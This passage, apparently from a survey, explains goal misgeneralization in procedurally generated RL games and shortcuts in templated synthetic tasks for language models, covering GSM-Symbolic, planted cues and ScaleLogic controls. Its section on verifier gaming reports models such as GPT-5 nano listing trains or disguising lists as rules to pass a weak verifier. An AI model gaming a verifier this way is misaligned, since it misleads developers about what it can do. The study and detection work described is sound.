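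In the dish game, what an agent learned did not depend on α alone. The researchers encoded the dish in six of the input grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used a single grid for each, even random sampling was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding grids for the dish made random sampling much more likely to fail, although the share of distinguishing levels and the reward for each goal stayed the same. The 1% threshold in this game, like the 2% threshold in CoinRun, is therefore specific to its set-up. The regret-based methods performed about the same however many grids showed the dish.

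Another variation resembles the earlier maze experiment with a growing cheese region. In the distinguishing levels, the researchers placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, then tested agents with cheese anywhere. Agents trained with random sampling scored low for every region size. The regret-based methods selected the distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned the intended goal from them.

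### Remaining failures

The guarantee in Theorem 2 holds for an ideal adversary, and the real ones fell short of it. Except for ACCEL with exact regret, each method failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold, which was always more than a trace. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust overall. In one test on the corner game, the researchers kept the walls and the starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Stronger methods handled more positions, but some agents did not go for the cheese when it was on certain isolated squares.

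Estimated regret was unreliable in the key game. In a level with ten keys and only three chests, the agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance, so the best return on record stays low and so does the estimate. The adversary then skips the levels that would correct the agent. This hurt ACCEL more than plain replay, probably because ACCEL can change the buffer more freely, so a biased estimate could skew its choice of levels further.

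When α was exactly zero, the standard version of ACCEL could not help either, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner or changed the numbers of keys and chests. Allowing one unrestricted edit per level, such as placing the cheese on any free square, let ACCEL fill its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevent the failure even at α = 0.

Regret-based selection does not require anyone to know what the proxy goal is, but it assumes that training can reach levels where the proxy and intended goals differ. Replay would therefore fail on the original CoinRun, where the coin never moves. An editing method would succeed only if the designer had made the coin's position adjustable, which requires less of the designer than noticing that agents ignore the coin.

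The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. This holds in CoinRun, which rewards collecting the coin. If it rewarded reaching the end of the course instead, an agent that ran past a moved coin would have no regret, and the adversary would have nothing to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often unreliable in such corner cases and suggest methods that treat the goal there as uncertain.

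### Remedies that need something else

Other remedies replace one or both of these assumptions with a different source of information.

| Remedy | Use of distinguishing levels | Source of information about the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based selection | Training, with rewards | A correct reward in those levels |
| ACE | Training, without rewards | A person's choice between two candidate goals |
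| Asking an expert | None before deployment | An expert who is available while the agent acts |
| Language-conditioned goals | None in principle | A description of the task in words |

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) belongs to a family of methods that produce several models which agree on the training data but rely on different features, and then pick the right one. Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and three other researchers developed the algorithm, which is proprietary. Armstrong and Gorman worked at the company Aligned AI.

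The agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels with the usual reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right and without receiving rewards, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from ordinary training and produced two hypotheses about what was rewarded, either reaching the right-hand end or reaching the coin.

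The researchers tried two ways to continue. In the first, a person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picks the one that shows the intended goal, which is one bit of feedback. In the second, called the prudent version, nobody chooses and the agent maximizes the average of the two hypotheses' scores. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels where the coins had been moved, using its own estimated reward.

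Of 50,000 test levels, the version with human feedback reached the coin in 71.70% and the prudent version in 65.42%, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent and 55.50% for the script. In one level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement because the ACE agent beat the script by 16.20 percentage points and the ordinary agent beat it by only 3.63. The ACE agent beat the ordinary agent by 12.57 points, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's title is wrong to refer to solving the problem. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it forms the hypotheses, so outsiders can't easily check the most important step.

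One bit is enough only because there are two candidates and one of them is right. With eight candidates, a person would need to provide three bits, which is still little feedback. It would be a more serious problem if none of the candidates matched the intended goal. The 50 exploration levels also came from a generator that someone had already changed to move the coin, so ACE still needs levels that distinguish the candidates, even though it doesn't need rewards in them.

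### Asking an expert

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Tu Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels hand over control to an expert when it seemed uncertain. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, that stood in for a human supervisor and chose the action when asked. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared scores at equal rates of asking, because they set no penalty for using the expert.

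They first measured uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities, for example by having the agent ask for help when its most likely action had a probability below some threshold. They set the thresholds using values recorded on ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask in about 20% of steps. With each of the five measures of this kind, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. No measure was clearly better than the others.

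But the agent rarely asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain only when the level failed to end as usual.

They then tried an anomaly detector, a model trained to give high scores to inputs unlike those in ordinary levels. It was barely better than the action probabilities when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. Neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random with a fixed probability. That agent did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the methods based on action probabilities, most likely because it spread its requests over the whole level and the expert could steer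 it early.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much well-timed requests for help could improve results by training two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when to ask. This training would be unrealistic in practice, but both controllers did far better than every other method, including the expert playing alone. The controller that received the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It asked near ledges, where the coins in its training levels often lay.

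Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the second-to-last layer held no information about the coin that the controller learned to use. Earlier layers may have held some, since Hilton and colleagues found a coin pattern inside another CoinRun network. Either way, an agent that has learned to disregard the coin has no reason to become uncertain and ask for help when the coin is in an odd place.

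The expert must also know the right action in the new situation, as it did in this experiment because it had trained on moved coins. The approach makes most sense when developers can't create the exceptional situations beforehand but can keep a competent person available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention it as an option for cases where every level developers have before deployment is non-distinguishing.

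### Describing the goal in words

CoinRun's reward fits two goals equally well on the training levels, but a written instruction can specify the intended one. Giulio Starace explored this idea in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe as an attempt to shift the agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal. The policy receives the instruction Z along with the image, and gives the probability of action a in situation s as π(a | s, Z).

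Language instructions could resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun without more varied levels, but only if the instructions varied. If every training level came with the instruction "get the coin" and had the coin at the far right, the agent could ignore the instruction and run right. If it also trained on other tasks, such as "touch the crate" or "go back to the start", it would have to read the instruction to earn the reward. The word "coin" would also have to appear in enough different tasks for the agent to connect it with the object.

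A language model can also supply the missing judgement during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the model identifies scenarios in which the agent is likely to fail, and its preferences are then used to train a reward model. As with the human choice in ACE, the result depends on whether the model's preferences match the task the designer intended.

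All of these remedies act on an agent whose goal is hard to read from its network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* makes the policy readable by training a decision tree, a branching series of tests, with a method called SYMPOL. In its grid world with a fixed goal and fixed lava, reading the tree showed before any test that the agent had not learned to seek the goal. The agent then got stuck in levels with the goal and lava in random places, which confirmed this. A designer who reads such a tree knows which feature to randomize. Reading a policy this way is much harder in CoinRun, where each image consists of 12,288 numbers and no single number represents the coin.

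## What language models pick up from templated synthetic tasks

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns from a very large body of existing text, a stage called pretraining. Many developers then train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Generators can produce an unlimited supply of these problems, as they do with game levels, and their fixed rules leave regularities in the problems too.

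### From seed to reward

A generator for language models builds a task from a template, a fixed pattern with gaps. It uses a seed to draw names, numbers or rules for the gaps and writes out the result as text. It can also calculate the right answer from the values it drew. A second program, the verifier, checks the model's reply and issues the reward. Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

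*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, for subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. Users can adjust the difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph, for example), the structure (the depth of a proof) and the style (variable names or the framing of the problem). In the paper's training runs, a correct answer earned 1.0 and correct formatting earned another 0.2.

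Those runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. The model writes several replies to the same problem, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight replies get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct reply has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The usual version also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes every token of a correct reply more likely, whether the model worked out the answer or got it some other way.

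According to Stojanovski and colleagues, generating tasks "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. That can't be strictly true of every task, since a task like spelling three-letter words backwards has a limited number of instances. When instances don't repeat, a model can't memorize particular problems, but it can still learn features that all the problems share.

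*RLVE* (2025), which describes a suite of 400 such environments, shows why a shortcut matters even when it gives the right answer. A model practises sorting to learn reasoning that may help with other problems, and a shortcut can bypass that reasoning. A developer who only wanted a sorted list would run a sorting program, which is faster and more reliable than a language model.

### A template that gives away the answer

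Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to combine several comparisons and writes this generator:

```
make_task(seed):
    rng = random numbers started from seed
    people = 4 different names drawn from a list of 50   # oldest first
    lines = "{people[i]} is older than {people[i+1]}." for i = 0, 1, 2
    question = lines + "Who is the oldest?"
    return question, people[0]

verify(reply, answer):
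    return 1 if the last word of reply is answer, otherwise 0
```

One seed might produce "Dev is older than Ana. Ana is older than Chloe. Chloe is older than Ben. Who is the oldest?" The generator can draw and order the names in about 5.5 million ways, so the model would seldom see the same problem twice. But the statements always run from oldest to youngest, so the first word is always the answer. A model that copies the first word earns the full reward on the training problems and on any held-out seed without comparing any ages.

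If the developer shuffles the three lines, the first word is the right answer only when the line about the oldest person comes first, which happens one time in three. Guessing among the four names would be right one time in four. A fall from 100% to about 33% on shuffled problems would reveal the shortcut, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

Shuffling leaves another regularity in place. The oldest person is the only one whose name never follows "than", so a model could answer by finding that name. This works as long as every line says "older than", but it fails on a sentence like "Ana is younger than Dev".

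The verifier can also be flawed. If the programmer had made it accept any reply containing the right name, a model could list all four people and get the reward every time, even on well-shuffled problems.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained small models such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a flaw planted in either the questions or the verifier. In one version, each maths question was numbered with its answer, so a question with the answer 42 was question 42. In the other, the questions were clean but the verifier also accepted any number divisible by 5. The researchers trained each model until its reward exceeded that of a control model trained without the flaw. The model trained on the numbered questions then did badly when the number was missing or misleading. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a cue, but not how often one would in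 ordinary training, because the researchers kept only hard questions and continued training until the shortcut's effect was visible in the reward.

### New names and numbers for old problems

Researchers can test whether a model depends on the surface features of a problem by changing those features and keeping the reasoning the same. Making the problems harder is less informative, because a model that reasons properly but makes occasional mistakes would also do worse. Stojanovski and colleagues found that the performance of the reasoning model o3-mini on graph problems fell 33.8% between the easy and hard settings. They suggested that models may be applying solution templates, but occasional mistakes could also explain the drop.

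*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems, and its lead author, Karl Cobbe, also led the work on CoinRun. Each template marked the names and numbers that could change, gave each a range of values, and added conditions such as divisibility so that answers stayed whole numbers. Each template produced 50 versions, which made 50 sets of 100 problems. The study tested 25 models on these sets, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

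GSM-Symbolic turns questions from the GSM8K math benchmark into templates and fills them with new names and numbers to generate many sets of variants. Models' scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst set of over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the generated sets. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did, and adding one or two clauses to the problems lowered scores further.

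Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that GSM8K questions might have leaked into the models' training data, which would raise scores on the original versions. They also concluded, more broadly, that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

### The dispute over the statistics

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* pointed out that much of this variation is what chance would produce. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

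√( p(1 − p) / 100 )

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions, which gives an expected standard deviation of 3.8 points between sets. The best and worst of 50 independent sets would then typically differ by about 17 points, and the observed gap was about 15.

The same post tested whether the drop in scores from the original questions to the new ones was statistically significant. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. To look for a general trend, the post took one model from each of seven families and found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047 using the largest model in each family, 0.078 using the smallest).

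Even that decline might come from larger numbers, which make arithmetic slips more likely, rather than from leaked questions. In one original problem a child has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and so can't produce the original problem. Using a separate test on addition, the post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges around the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

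Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the shift runs through the whole dataset. They ran 20 of the open models again and, for each one, fitted

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a + b · variant + c · γ + u

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The term "variant" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template, which all its versions share. The quantity γ adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. For the toy problem it is about 5.1, and with 300 toys and 50 of each named kind it would be about 7.6.

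Without the γ term, eight of the 20 models showed a significant difference between original and generated questions. With the term added, only four of those eight still did. When the prompt asked for a short Python program instead of a worked answer, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic, large numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight.

The remaining differences had no single cause. Gemma-2b did as well on the new versions once the prompt had it list the given quantities first, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of them. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from the original study, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a test made from templates can have its own regularities, in this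 case a tendency to draw larger numbers.

### An extra clause that changes nothing

In their 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to math word problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

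Every model did significantly worse on problems with the extra clause, as the ICLR Blogposts analysis confirmed. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Giving the models eight worked examples of the same question without the clause did not generally help.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the problems in the models' training data contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, the models had picked up a regularity of school maths problems, in which every number is needed for the solution.

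*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original problems with extra clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 generated questions, of which 945 were usable. On these, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a reasonable reader might think mattered, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

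The post concludes that the models sensibly guessed that a detail in the question was there for a reason. This is convincing for the basketball problem but less so for the kiwis, since a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count. The audit was also strict and somewhat arbitrary. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while a second auditor, Claude Opus, would have kept 36%, though the drop was no longer significant under either. The clauses that pass such an audit may be the ones least likely to mislead a model. With 117 questions, a 2-point drop amounts to two or three answers, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

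Still, these models handled an unfamiliar extra clause as long as it was plainly irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they fail whenever a problem departs from its usual pattern.

### Listing the trains

In GSM-Symbolic, the way of scoring answers was never in doubt. It is the central issue in Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a study from April 2026. They used SLR-Bench, a generated benchmark in which a model sees descriptions of toy trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and must write the shortest logical rule that explains the labels. A small example in the same style, with three trains:

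```
Facts:   has_car(train1, carA).   colour(carA, green).
         has_car(train2, carB).   colour(carB, yellow).
         has_car(train3, carC).   colour(carC, green).
Labels:  train1 and train3 are eastbound, train2 is westbound.
```

The intended answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a green car". The usual verifier runs the model's answer as a small logic program and checks that it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. It is a natural choice because the same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing text would reject correct answers.

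A model can satisfy the verifier by listing the eastbound trains, as in "train1 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound", instead of finding a rule that describes them. Helff and colleagues found such lists in answers from GPT-5 mini. They also found a disguised version from GPT-5, which looks like a rule but names particular cars, as in "a train is eastbound if it has carA or carC".

To detect both, they devised isomorphic perturbation testing. The program renames every train and car but leaves the colours and other attributes alone, then runs the same answer on the renamed problem, which is logically equivalent to the original.

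| Answer to the example | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a green car | Accepted | Accepted |
| train1 and train3 are eastbound | Accepted | Rejected |
| A train is eastbound if it has carA or carC | Accepted | Rejected |

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. It detects only reliance on names, so a model that described each eastbound train separately ("has a green car with two wheels, or a long red car, or ...") would pass both checks, even though it also listed cases instead of finding what the trains have in common.

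### Which models took the shortcut

Each model answered 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. In the table, "original names" is the share of answers in the hardest tier that the usual verifier would have accepted, calculated here by adding the shortcuts to the published accuracy. "New names" is the published accuracy, which counts only answers that still pass after the renaming.

| Model | RLVR training | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tier, original names | Hardest tier, new names |
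|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 83 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 32 | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 0 | 7% | 7% |
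| GPT-5 (chat) | Presumed not | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Presumed not | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 0 | 1% | 1% |

With the usual verifier, GPT-5 nano would have ranked first on the hardest tasks and GPT-5 third. After the renaming, GPT-5 ranks first and GPT-5 nano falls to 3%. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

Most of the shortcuts occurred in difficult tasks. Helff and colleagues divided the benchmark into 20 levels of complexity and counted 40 shortcuts in the first ten and 458 in the last ten. They attribute this to models finding the rule when that is easy and falling back on a list when it isn't.

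Giving a model more computation for its reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and about 84 at high. It also solved more tasks properly, with genuine solutions on the hardest tier rising from 8% to 44%. But the share of accepted answers that were shortcuts also grew, from none at low effort to about a quarter at medium and a third at high.

Helff and colleagues find the disguised lists especially worrying and suggest that training may reward models for concealing what they do. A simpler possibility is that a model with no rule presents its list as a rule because the task asks for one. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't show whether the model follows the strategy explicitly in its reasoning.

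### What the comparison of model families can show

According to the paper's summary, taking shortcuts is specific to models trained with RLVR. In the table, every model that took shortcuts had this training or presumably did, and no model without it took any. GPT-4o never listed trains, although it was capable of doing so and failed nearly all the hardest tasks. So a lack of ability doesn't fully explain why some models took shortcuts and others didn't.

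The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- OpenAI has not said how it trained these models. The training labels for the GPT models are presumptions, as the paper states.
- OLMo-3 7B and 32B had RLVR training, and neither took a single shortcut. RLVR was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour.
- The families differ in size, pretraining data and length of reasoning. GPT-5 mini at high effort used 13.1 million tokens on the benchmark and GPT-4o used 0.3 million.
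- Only 47% to 61% of the Ministral models' answers had valid syntax, compared with at least 93% for the others. An answer that doesn't run can't pass as a shortcut.

Long reasoning is a plausible alternative cause. A model that reasons at length may check its draft answer against the labelled trains, and a list always passes that check. The model could then settle on a list even if it was never rewarded for one. But this wouldn't explain why the OLMo-3 models, which used even more tokens, produced no lists.

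The closest to a fair comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which Helff and colleagues describe as the same set-up with longer RLVR training. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13. That fits their view that continued training reinforces the shortcut, but 13 in 1,000 is small, and the newer model also solved fewer of the easiest tasks (81% instead of 99%), so its use of shortcuts was not the only thing that changed.

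### Two training runs with different verifiers

A controlled experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the usual verifier and the other using the verifier that renames the trains. Everything else was identical, and they scored both copies with both verifiers throughout.

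In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score from the usual verifier then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

Since the copies differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that training with a weak verifier can lead a model to list cases, and that a stricter one removes the incentive. The paper describes one run for each verifier, on a 7-billion-parameter model and a single benchmark. Both copies were trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning itself. It also doesn't show where GPT-5 nano learned to list cases, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which verifiers were used to train it.

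### Where the parallel with level generators holds

The template that puts the oldest person first creates a shortcut much like the one in CoinRun. The verifier rewards only the right name, and CoinRun rewards only reaching the coin. In both, testing on held-out seeds can't expose the shortcut, but moving the oldest person or the coin does. The numbered questions in the experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues follow the same pattern, with a cue planted in the data, much as Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in the corner of their mazes.

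The renaming test also resembles a distinguishing level, but it takes place after the model has answered. A CoinRun agent has to play the altered level and may play it badly. In the renaming test, the program scores the same answer twice, so neither luck nor an unfamiliar problem can explain a difference between the two scores.

### Where it fails

A model that lists trains loses no reward, unlike a CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin, because the usual verifier accepts the list on every task, including new ones. Under Shah and colleagues' distinction, listing trains is therefore specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization.

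Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's levels taught agents to look for it, but giving the trains new names in every training problem would not stop a model from listing them, because it can read the new names in the problem. To prevent this, the names have to change after the model has answered. Training methods that select high-regret levels wouldn't help either, because a model that lists the cases already earns the maximum reward and so has zero regret.

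Pretraining is the other large difference. CoinRun's agents began with no skills, but a language model often already has the skill that the task is meant to teach. In one experiment by Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 89.7% of the arithmetic problems before any training on the generator. A model gains less from a shortcut when it can already solve the problems, which may be why models in the SLR-Bench study listed cases mostly when the rule was hard to find.

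Models can also pick up regularities from pretraining that would not be visible in the generator's code. A model may have seen the GSM8K questions on which a template is based, or have learned from thousands of school problems that every number given is needed for the answer.

CoinRun's agent received only images and a reward, with no instructions about the coin. The trains task includes written instructions to find a minimal rule that captures the pattern, so a model that lists the trains instead has read a description of what the developer wanted.

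Finally, because a language model can attempt almost any problem in text, researchers can test it on problems that did not come from a generator. After training on generated mathematics from the Reasoning Gym library, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. A habit that worked only on the generator's templates would not have produced that gain. The same training raised its GSM8K score by only 0.5 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1 points on MATH. The amount of transfer therefore depends on the model and the benchmark, just as it depended on the game when Justesen and colleagues tested their agents on human-made levels.

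## Removing shortcuts from templated tasks

A programmer can often remove a shortcut from a task generator before any model trains on it, by varying whatever the shortcut depends on. Placing CoinRun's coin at random is one example, but a written problem contains many more cues to vary. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five such controls in its logic problem generator, ScaleLogic.

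A ScaleLogic problem lists facts and if-then rules about one or two people, then usually offers four statements, only one of which follows from the list. The generator works backwards from each statement. To support "Alice is furry", it might add the rule "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is furry", then a rule that leads to "Alice is a mammal", and so on to a chosen depth, where it states the last premise as a fact. Wang and colleagues call the facts and rules axioms, and the axioms behind one statement form its proof tree. Each step uses new properties, so the statement has only one proof. The generator leaves one tree whole and corrupts one axiom in each of the others by deleting it or by adding or removing a "not".

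### Five controls

Each control blocks a way to pick the right statement without following the rules:

- The generator names properties with random five-letter strings, new in every problem. A model can't use general knowledge, such as that cats are furry, or learn that certain words tend to be right.
- It draws people's names afresh from a pool of 26, so no name goes with a particular answer.
- It picks the corrupted axiom uniformly from the proof tree. If it always deleted the last rule, a model could discard every statement that no rule leads to.
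- It randomizes polarity, meaning whether a property appears with or without "not". Otherwise, "not" might occur mainly in the corrupted trees.
- It shuffles the axioms and the options, so their order gives nothing away.

A generator without these controls might produce the following problem, an invented example with three options:

```
Alice is a cat.
If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal.
If Alice is a mammal, Alice is furry.
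Alice is a pet.
If Alice is a pet, Alice is tame.
Alice is not small.
If Alice is small, Alice is quick.
If Alice is quick, Alice is loud.
Options: (A) Alice is furry. (B) Alice is friendly. (C) Alice is loud.
```

The answer is A, and a model could find it because cats are furry, or because A is always right. It could also discard B, which appears in no rule, and C, whose chain contains the only "not". With the controls, a problem of the same size might look like this:

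```
If Tina is not gelto, Tina is not nivak.
Tina is not dorvu.
If Tina is quneb, Tina is not fathu.
If Tina is melip, Tina is not sakot.
If Tina is not jurem, Tina is gelto.
If Tina is not fathu, Tina is wopil.
Tina is not jurem.
If Tina is not dorvu, Tina is melip.
Options: (A) Tina is wopil. (B) Tina is not nivak. (C) Tina is not sakot.
```

Now the answer is C. Tina is not dorvu, so she is melip, and therefore she is not sakot. Option A fails because nothing establishes that Tina is quneb, and option B fails because its rule requires "not gelto" and she is gelto. Every option has a rule leading to it, and "not" occurs in all three chains.

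The uniform draw weakens the missing-rule cue but doesn't remove it, because the draw sometimes selects the last rule. In ScaleLogic's simplest setting, a chain of depth 8 has nine axioms. A guesser that discards options without a rule leading to them, then picks at random, would be right about 28% of the time, against 25% for random guessing among all the options. At depth 1 it would be right about 47% of the time. These figures leave out the distracting rules (up to five) that ScaleLogic also adds. Some of them lead to an existing statement from a premise that nothing establishes, which makes the cue less reliable.

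### Checks on ScaleLogic

Wang and colleagues checked the answer key with Z3, a program that decides whether one statement follows from others. They sampled 1,000 problems from each configuration, and in every problem the marked option followed and the others did not. Wrong labels must be rare, then, but this check would not detect a generator that always put the right answer first.

Reinforcement learning on problems of depth 8, with the richest set of logical rules, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new problems from 34% to 90%. A symbolic theorem prover then checked each step the trained model asserted in 1,768 correct replies. About 95% of the steps were true, and in 89% of the replies the earlier steps supported the final answer. This is reasonable evidence against crude guessing, although a model could also choose an answer first and write a valid derivation afterwards.

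Three comparison models trained on the same problems without a reward for correct answers. The last column gives the average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Imitating written proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

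The model that imitated proofs did best on new seeds but lost half its score elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to severe specialization and forgetting, so it isn't evidence of a surface shortcut. It does show that we can learn little about training's other effects from a score on new seeds.

Wang and colleagues did not report how well a model does when it sees only the options or a scrambled problem. They also did not switch off any of the controls to see whether a model would then learn the corresponding shortcut. The case for the individual controls therefore rests more on how the generator works than on measurements.

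### Skewed answers

Shuffling spreads the right answers evenly over the options, but a yes-or-no task has no options to shuffle. Suppose the task is to decide whether a statement follows from some rules, and the generator creates "no" problems by deleting a rule, which makes them shorter. Half of the problems are long, and 90% of those have the answer "yes", compared with 30% of the short ones. Overall, 60% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets an average reward of 0.60 per problem.

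A model that looks only at some feature f, such as length, can earn

Σ_f P(f) · max_a P(a | f)

where a is the answer. Here that is ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.7 = 0.80. The programmer could discard a third of the "yes" problems to make the two answers equally common, but this would defeat only the constant guesser:

| Generator | Always "yes" | Judging by length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Half "yes" overall | 0.50 | 0.81 |
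| Half "yes" at each length | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A better approach is to draw the answer and the length first, independently of each other, and then build a problem that has both.

A skewed generator can also stall training. If every reply in a GRPO group says "yes", all the advantages are zero, so a model that has settled on one answer gets no signal to change.

### Baselines without the necessary information

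A programmer can balance a cue such as length only after thinking of it. A model that lacks the information needed to solve the task can reveal cues nobody has thought of, much as the blind policy did for Procgen. An answer-only baseline is given the options without the problem, while a shuffled-input baseline is given all the words in an order that destroys their meaning. Shuffling the lines of a ScaleLogic problem would change nothing, because their order is already random. The programmer would have to shuffle the properties among the rules, which keeps the word counts but breaks the logical chains. If a model still scored above chance, it would be using something other than the logic.

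These baselines need training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) shows this with a language model given only the text of questions about images and videos. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, which come from templates, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require vision. Guessing would score about 25%. Training on the text added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. The untrained model had missed patterns that it easily learned with training. A programmer should train such a baseline on some problems and score it on others, since it could otherwise memorize the answers.

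The choice of baseline model also matters. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, takes a majority vote of three language models that are given only the answer choices, because individual models disagree about which questions have shortcuts. Accuracy on the flagged questions tended to be slightly lower than on the others.

*ABCD* (2026) removes the meaning from its whole dataset by using random words for the questions and answers, and it spreads the right answers evenly over the options. A model that reliably beats guessing must therefore be using a cue in the format or the prompt. Some models did use such cues, and their written output referred directly to the answers to other questions in the prompt.

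### Splitting by template and rule

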